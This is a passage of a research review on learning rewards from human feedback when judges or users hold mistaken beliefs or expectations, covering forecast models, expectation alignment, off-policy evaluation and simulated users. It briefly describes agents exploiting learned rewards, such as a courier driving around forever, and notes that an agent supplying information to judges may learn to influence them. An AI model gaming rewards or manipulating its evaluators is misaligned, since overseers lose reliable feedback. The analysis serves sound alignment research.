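If the judge had missed both flaws, the scores would contain no information about what flaws are worth, and a reward function that favours flaws would fit the scores just as well. Lang and Forré prove that the true return can be recovered if the real features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of feature lists that the judge has perceived. They call such a belief model "complete". Judges may therefore misread many examples, but they must sometimes recognise every kind of problem that can occur.

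Background knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another example, Lang and Forré infer how much a child likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons from her scores for four stories. Three stories are enough for someone who already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

All this assumes that the developer knows the judge's features and perceptions, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They show that a broader model is enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. The broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, it gives the correct return.

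Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. One copy would process the full events, and another would process what the judge saw while imitating a typical judge's understanding. Developers would use the judge's scores to fit the values to the second copy, then apply those values to the first. Lang and Forré have not tested the idea, and they call the imitation of human blind spots its most speculative part. A model prompted to answer like a typical person may still represent internally what that person would have missed.

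### Forecasts of what comes next

Judges can also see everything correctly and be wrong about what would have happened next. They usually compare short extracts, called partial trajectories, and a chess player who sees ten moves will judge them partly by how the game is likely to end. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three accounts of how people score an extract that ends in state $s_T$:

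- Reward so far: $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$.
- Advantage: $\sum_t \big[Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\big]$, which measures how each action compares with the best one available. Its negative is called regret.
- Forecast: $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come.

Their example is a robot looking for treasure. A version with numbers puts the robot in a corridor of six squares, starting on square 2. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure on square 6 gives 10. In extract A the robot moves one square left, and in extract B it moves two squares right. One judge knows the corridor ends in a wall. Another thinks a robot that leaves on the left comes back in on the right, which would put square 1 one move from the treasure.

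| Score | A: one square left | B: two squares right | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −1 | −2 | A |
| Advantage in the real corridor | −2 | 0 | B |
| Forecast by the judge who knows about the wall | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 | B |
| Forecast by the mistaken judge | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 | A |

Reward so far favours A only because A is shorter, which is an implausible reason for someone who wants the treasure to choose it. Advantage gives the sensible answer if the judge's map is right. But suppose the mistaken judge chooses A, and the training procedure uses a map that includes the wall and models the judge as having the same map. The procedure will then infer that there must be something valuable at the left-hand end.

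The forecast model avoids this by learning two functions from the choices, the reward $r$ and the judge's forecast $V$. $V$ includes the mistaken judge's high expectations for square 1, and the agent then discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and its own map. Choices between extracts that end on the same square make it possible to distinguish $r$ from $V$, because those extracts have the same forecast and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

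Marklund and Van Roy prove that the $r$ obtained in this way ranks policies as the judge would. The proof assumes that judges compare extracts by imagining how each would continue, always with the same beliefs about how the agent acts and how the world responds. It also assumes they believe that where an extract ends makes no difference in the very long run. The forecast model still works for judges who consider only the reward so far, because their forecast is zero everywhere. If judges instead compare advantages calculated from a wrong map, none of the three models reliably recovers what the judges want.

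In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two judges wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The procedure recovered the same reward from both. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons, and larger forecasts slowed learning considerably. Learning was faster when the compared extracts ended on the same square. The simulated judges chose exactly as the forecast model assumes, so the experiment is not evidence that people choose this way.

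According to Marklund and Van Roy, an influential 2017 experiment learned rewards from human choices by treating those choices as reflecting reward so far, yet the learned rewards anticipated later ones. This is some indirect evidence that the human judges were looking ahead.

### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes the case where judges look ahead but the training procedure assumes they do not. If the judges compare single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the judges' forecast plus a constant. The agent then earns reward for being in a promising position, even if no good outcome follows.

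This can be disastrous even if the forecast is correct. The example has three states, which we can picture as a courier's working day. The courier waits for an order, which arrives with probability 1/15 at each step. Driving to the customer then gives a reward of −1, the delivery gives 20, and the courier goes back to waiting. A full round takes 17 steps on average, so the best policy averages a reward of 19/17, or about 1.1, per step.

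Compared with waiting, being on the road has a value of 16.8 and making a delivery has a value of 18.9. If these values become the reward, the courier earns the most by driving around with the parcel forever. This earns 16.8 per step, compared with an average of 2.1 for doing the job properly, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, the courier would still drive around forever if the learned reward were 87% true reward and 13% value.

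Marklund and colleagues note that designers who write rewards by hand often cause the same confusion, because they reward means as well as ends to speed up learning. Designers can avoid it by using a kind of reward shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It adds rewards only for changes in value, so it adds none for staying on the road. The researchers expect serious trouble where the real reward is hard to reach again and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. The problem may be milder in other environments.

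### Beliefs about the agent's abilities

A judge's forecast also depends on how well they think the agent will act. In an example from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a judge who assumes perfect driving will recommend it, and the trained car may drive off the cliff.

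The researchers propose a preference model that uses advantages calculated for the policy the judge imagines the agent will follow. Suppose the safe option is worth 0 and the risky one leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1. A judge who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time values the risky option at 0.8. If the trained agent actually wins 30% of the time, the risky option is worth −0.4.

A judge's ideal beliefs are those that lead to the best trained policy, given the comparisons the judge has to make. With unlimited, error-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any policy, judges should assume perfect behaviour. Otherwise, they should often assume imperfect behaviour. In the researchers' simulations, agents typically did best when the judge's beliefs were closest to this ideal.

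This advice suits agents that simply learn to prefer the actions that judges prefer, because the judges' view of what an agent can safely attempt becomes part of its policy and so needs to be accurate. Marklund and Van Roy's aim of removing the judge's beliefs from the result seems to conflict with this advice, but it suits agents that extract a reward and then plan for themselves, since they can replace the judge's forecast with a better one.

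The same researchers tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. They primed one group of participants to think of the car as safe and another to think of it as unsafe, with a third group as a control. Participants then compared driving videos. Of 259 people recruited, 146 remained after filtering, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

Preferences differed across the three groups (p = 0.033) and between the two primed groups (p = 0.015). The effect size for the two primed groups was 0.31 (Cliff's delta). If there were no ties, this would mean that when one person is drawn at random from each primed group, the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score about two times out of three.

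The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent's abilities can change preferences, though the effect is moderate and more than four in ten recruits are missing from the data. Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear what people assume about a car without priming. The study did not require the priming to be true, so it shows that developers can change judges' preferences, while the evidence that accurate beliefs produce better agents comes from the simulations.

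### What the designer expected

Mistaken beliefs also affect rewards that people write themselves. A designer who thinks that a delivery robot cannot cross a flower bed has no reason to write a penalty for crossing it. Sreedharan and Mechergui (2024), in *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer expected to happen. Their framework, expectation alignment, has four parts:

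- the designer's model of the robot and its surroundings;
- the robot's own, correct model;
- the written reward;
- a set of expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states, such as "always avoid the flower bed".

A reward satisfies the designer if every policy they think it could produce meets their expectations in their own model. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates an expectation. Sreedharan and Mechergui prove that sometimes no reward works in both models. For example, a reward for reaching one place might be safe in the designer's model but lead the robot into danger in reality, while a reward for reaching another place is safe in reality but dangerous in the designer's model. Searching for the designer's "true" reward cannot succeed in such cases, but the expectations still apply in both models.

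Their algorithm handles expectations about places to reach and places to avoid. It first finds all the best policies for the written reward in the designer's model. It treats states that all these policies visit as possible goals, and states that none of them visit as possibly forbidden. The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there is none, it asks the designer about the states that cause the conflict. For example, a robot that finds the garden path blocked would ask whether it may cross the flower bed, instead of assuming it may because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

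Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with simulated designers who were wrong about things like obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and took between 3 and 225 seconds. The task with the most questions had a grid of 121 squares. A rival method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers one intended reward from the written one, took less than a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

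The second comparison is somewhat unfair, because inverse reward design cannot ask questions and the researchers had replaced its main inference step. They say that their method never violates an expectation, but this requires that the robot knows the designer's mistaken model, the designer expects optimal behaviour, and the answers to the robot's questions are right. The published formula requires the robot to visit each goal with a frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies, so a working version needs a threshold above zero.

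### Modelling beliefs or correcting them

A developer who suspects that judges have mistaken beliefs can model those beliefs and allow for them, or correct them before asking for feedback.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives some reason to model people's biases. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, let a robot infer rewards from their behaviour, and measured how much probability it gave to the true reward. With the right model of the bias, the robot often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. In small random environments with the longest demonstrations, the two most informative biases were mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Optimism about chance events was the most informative, followed by a distorted sense of how far one's actions control them.

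Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour because it varies more with what the person wants. In one example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed. A driver who likes speed but plans only a short time ahead starts to overtake, which reveals the preference.

When the robot wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed rationality. But the robot learned from simulated actions, and judges' comparisons may be less informative than actions.

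The developer must therefore know at least roughly what the judge gets wrong, and the feedback may not show this. A judge who scores noon parcels at 8 might be 90% sure that they are intact and value a damaged one at −10. Another judge who gives the same score might be only 50% sure that they are intact and value a damaged one at 6. Both score closed boxes identically, but only the first has been misled about what the courier is doing.

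Separating beliefs from goals also assumes that the judge cares only about what happens. A judge who enjoys feeling hopeful will prefer an extract in which the robot spends time in promising places, even if both extracts end on the same square. The forecast model would assign reward to those places and keep rewarding the agent for visiting them, even where the judge's hope came from a false map.

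Correcting a judge's beliefs removes the need for a psychological model, but somebody has to know the truth and be able to convey it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends informing or priming judges about what the agent can do. The relevant abilities are those the agent will have after training, and nobody knows these for certain when the judges give feedback. If the agent supplies the information, it may also learn to influence the judges. Priming that changes preferences whether or not it is true could just as easily make judges too trusting.

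Developers can combine the two approaches by showing judges everything in a few cases. Suppose they open some of the noon boxes, and the judge scores intact parcels at 10 and damaged ones at −10. A score of 8 for a closed box then implies a belief of 90%, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The opened boxes also show that only half of the parcels are intact, so the developer learns both what the judge wants and how far the judge's belief is off. This works if judges average over the possibilities as the theory assumes and the opened boxes are a fair sample. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest mixing a few expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap ones. Combining the approaches does not help when nobody can observe the outcome, because the result is decades away or the work is too difficult for any judge to check.

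## Evaluating a policy whose worth depends on expectations

Even if a developer knows exactly how a user's satisfaction depends on what the user expected, they still have to find out whether a new policy would be better than the old one. The usual tests can give the wrong answer, because users eventually adjust their expectations to the new policy.

### Records made under an old policy

Trying a new policy on real users can be slow, expensive or harmful. Developers therefore often use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the new policy's value from records of what happened under an old one. If record $i$ contains a context $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, the basic estimate in Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, is

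$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

The fraction gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often.

Suppose the courier has been delivering on half the days, at random, and users expect this. Each arrival scores 15 and each missing parcel −15. To evaluate a policy of delivering every day, the formula gives each delivery a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each empty day a weight of 0. The estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 15 = 15. But once users expect a delivery every day, each arrival scores only 10.

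An error like this can reverse a decision. If each delivery costs 15, the results are:

| Policy | Reweighted estimate | Value once users have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver every day | 0 | −5 |
| Deliver half of the time | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Never deliver | −15 | 0 |

Reweighting puts the best policy last.

The parcel example violates "consistency", the assumption that the reward in a given context depends only on the action in that context. The reward for a delivery also depends on how often the courier usually delivers. Douglas and colleagues warn that consistency may also fail on social platforms, where users affect one another.

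More records would not correct the parcel estimate. A good choice of old policy can greatly reduce random error. In one of Douglas and colleagues' simulations, 1,000 records from such a policy were as useful as 100,000 records of actions chosen uniformly at random. Even with such a policy, the parcel estimate would still be 15, because every user in the records expected a 50% chance.

Checks for gaps in the records can also miss the problem. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for deciding whether to trust such an estimate for a new advertising system or run a live test. The rule checks for cases that the old system rarely produced. Deliveries make up half of the courier's records, so the rule would find nothing missing. Malmir and colleagues explicitly assume that the same advertisement brings the same distribution of rewards under both systems.

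The figure of 15 does have a meaning. It is what daily delivery would earn from users who still have their old expectations. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies problems in which the policy in use changes the environment, and writes $V_{M(\pi)}(\pi')$ for the value of policy $\pi'$ in the environment that policy $\pi$ creates. In this notation,

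$$V_{M(\text{half})}(\text{daily}) = 15, \qquad V_{M(\text{daily})}(\text{daily}) = 10.$$

Reweighting estimates the value of 15, but a developer who wants the best long-run policy needs the value of 10. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to maximise this second kind of value.

### Data that would repair the estimate

A developer who knows the satisfaction formula only needs to estimate what users will expect under the new policy. Without the formula, the developer also has to learn how satisfaction changes with expectations, which requires recording each user's expectation as part of the context.

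That restores consistency, but nobody in the records expected certain delivery. Reweighting requires "overlap", which means the old records must include every kind of case the new policy would produce. When overlap fails, *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) shows how to calculate a range instead of a single value by assuming that rewards change smoothly. For example, suppose the satisfaction from an arrival changes by at most 0.2 for each percentage point of expectation. Moving from 50% to certainty could then change it by up to 10, so the value of daily delivery lies between 5 and 25. If delivery cost 15, the developer could not tell whether it was worth the cost.

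Records from users with other expectations would narrow the range. If an arrival scores 20 with users who expected nothing and 15 with those who expected a 50% chance, extrapolating in a straight line gives 10 for those who are certain. But people who expect more may differ in other ways, such as being more cheerful. It would be safer to vary expectations at random, for instance by introducing the reliable service earlier in some areas.

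### How long a live test should run

A live test can also measure the wrong value if it ends too early. Suppose users start with an expected value of 5 and move halfway towards each outcome. Under daily delivery, their satisfaction is 15 on the first day, 12.5 on the second and 11.25 on the third. A one-week test would measure an average of 11.4, although satisfaction has fallen to 10.1 by the seventh day.

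Software companies have seen the same pattern. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and total clicks on the page rose by 4.7%, but the extra clicks on the button fell quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

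Developers can measure this kind of adaptation with a staggered test. They randomly assign users to groups that receive the new policy at different times, then compare the groups on the same day. On the eighth day, parcel users who had already received daily delivery for a week would score about 10, and users just starting would score 15 on average. The difference of −5 is the effect of getting used to the service. Sadeghi and colleagues also offer a simpler statistical test that does not need staggered groups. If that test shows that users are still learning, they usually recommend a longer experiment.

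Other effects grow over time because people need practice before a new feature becomes useful. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a way to predict long-term effects of both kinds from short experiments. Such predictions could save time, but they depend on users continuing to adapt as the model assumes.

### What people learn afterwards

A test can copy a policy exactly and still mislead if participants learn something afterwards that ordinary users would not, or the other way round. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's clothing example, people may follow fashion if their tastes stay private but wear what they like if their tastes will come out. Someone with taste $t$ who wears colour $c$ gets a utility of

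$$-(t-c)^2 - (1-t_c)^2,$$

where $t_c$ is what observers conclude about the person's taste and 1 is the fashionable level.

Take a person whose taste is 1.6, and suppose that everyone else wears colour 1 and that observers read any other colour as a sign of an extreme taste, 0 or 2:

| | Wears the fashionable colour, 1 | Wears their own colour, 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes stay private | −0.36 | −1 |
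| Everyone's taste comes out later | −0.72 | −0.36 |

The better choice changes from one row to the other, even though the rows differ only in what observers learn after everyone has dressed. Satisfaction scores alone would not show this change, because the best choice is worth −0.36 in both rows.

Suppose a clothing company tests its recommendations on volunteers who know that it will publish their tastes at the end of the trial. The volunteers would wear what they liked, and the company might wrongly conclude that its customers do not care about fashion. A parcel company could make a similar mistake by sending trial participants a monthly report on the courier's reliability that other customers never receive.

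### Self-reports and behaviour

The most direct way to measure satisfaction is to ask, but a single score doesn't separate the value of the outcome from the effect of the user's expectations. A user who values a parcel at 10 and thought it had a 50% chance of coming might rate its arrival 15. So might a user who values it at 15 and was certain it would come. If delivery becomes certain and both users know it, the first user's score falls to 10 and the second's stays at 15. Asking users about their expectations before the outcome would distinguish the two cases. Like the judges in RLHF, users also rate what they believe happened, so they may approve of a parcel that is broken inside its box.

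Even so, people's ratings contain information that automatic measures leave out. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then rated the AI agent that served them. The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state, was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived. But someone who is only pretending to need a flight may not be very disappointed to miss it, so we can probably learn more from the study about quality of service than about hope or disappointment.

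Behaviour is easier to collect, but it often doesn't show how people feel. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had a language model label users' replies in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model classed 14% of the replies as critical, 1% as praise and 85% as neither. Some dissatisfied users may leave without replying. Changes in behaviour can also be misleading, as when confusion led to more clicks on Microsoft's button.

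### Simulated users

Language models that play the user, like the one that supplied the rewards in *RLVER*, seem to avoid these problems. Developers can question them as often as they like and have them write down the simulated user's feelings, though these may not match what real users feel.

Naous and colleagues trained simulators to write a private evaluation of the assistant before each message. It includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and three shorter items, such as whether the assistant followed the instruction. Training different versions of a model with 12 billion parameters revealed a trade-off between accurate feedback and realistic conversation:

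| What the simulator writes privately | Agreement with users on when to criticise (out of 100) | Correlation with labelled ratings | Statistical similarity to human writing (1 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 76.4 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Thought only | 71.2 | No rating | 0.83 |
| All five items | 73.0 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The differences are modest, but they suggest that a simulator that sounds more like a person does not necessarily give better ratings. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred the labelled ratings from the conversations, so they were not the users' own.

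Naous and colleagues therefore also compared their simulators' ratings with real ratings from 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The correlations were 0.38 to 0.40, against 0.24 to 0.34 for models that were only instructed to act like users. This is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, train a simulator to describe a user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and way of communicating. During training, a language model scores each description by how well it fits what the user wrote. In a test with 111 people, each participant replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the alternatives. They judged only written replies,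 so the study does not show whether the simulator described their emotions correctly. Its success also may not carry over to other settings. Zhou and colleagues tested a HumanLM model on their customer-service tasks, and it scored 46.9 out of 100 for similarity to real users. The best of their 31 simulators scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Other projects check something other than accuracy. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated beliefs and moods to train assistants, and describes them as "simulator-defined control variables, not measurements of a real user's mental state". Human reviewers checked a sample of 1,240 conversations for coherence and passed 98% of them. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees rated simulated patients, which tests the simulator against experts' ideas of patients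 rather than patients themselves.

The errors are systematic. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users were too cooperative and gave overly positive ratings, with GPT-5.1 overestimating the overall score by 18% of the scale. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another changed the same agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points.

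When comparing policies, the most important property of a simulated user is how its reactions change with the assistant's behavior. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when the assistant's position was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

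Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to the human rate, but did not make it respond to whether the assistant agreed with it. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did respond to this much as people do, although they pushed back far more often. Language models did the labelling in this study, and counting some of Luna's reworded requests as pushback would shrink its gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Even then, Luna would understate how much the assistant's agreement affects people's reactions.

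None of these studies recorded what people expected before the assistant answered, so they do not show whether simulated disappointment rises with expectations as human disappointment does. Simulators may also reflect outdated expectations. Naous and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people accustomed to the assistants of the time, and users of a better assistant may be harder to please. *Wrong Together* (2026) recommends checking simulated estimates, and any corrections to them, against human evidence, and cites a warning that success on past studies cannot guarantee success on new ones.

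### A test procedure

The following procedure is an inference from this evidence, not an established method:

1. Before the outcome, ask a random sample of users how likely they think it is. Leave the others unasked, to see whether the question itself changes how people feel.
2. Introduce the new policy to randomly chosen groups at different times. Let them learn afterwards what they would learn in normal service, and no more.
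3. Measure expectations and satisfaction again after users have adapted, and continue until both stop changing.
4. Report outcomes and feelings separately.
5. Compare what users expected with what happened, to check whether their beliefs became more accurate.

The parcel shows why the last two steps are needed. Suppose that one company starts delivering every day, while another keeps delivering half of the time but persuades its users to expect nothing:

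| | Parcels delivered | Users' expectation | Average satisfaction | Error in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old service | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| Reliable service | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 points |
| Gloomy forecasts | 50% | 0% | 10 | 50 points |

Satisfaction rises by 10 in both cases, and only the other columns show that one company improved its service while the other misled its users. In practice, the pessimistic forecasts might stop raising satisfaction as users compared them with the actual deliveries, and the repeated measurements would reveal this.

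Simulated users could help developers choose which policies to test, but the evidence does not support using them to replace the people in steps 1 to 5. Results from one city may also not hold in another, because users can settle on different expectations when there are several equilibria.

The accuracy check works only if the outcome becomes known in time. A pension's outcome may not be known for decades. Until then, the developer can only compare the saver's expectations with the best available forecast, which may come from the system being tested.
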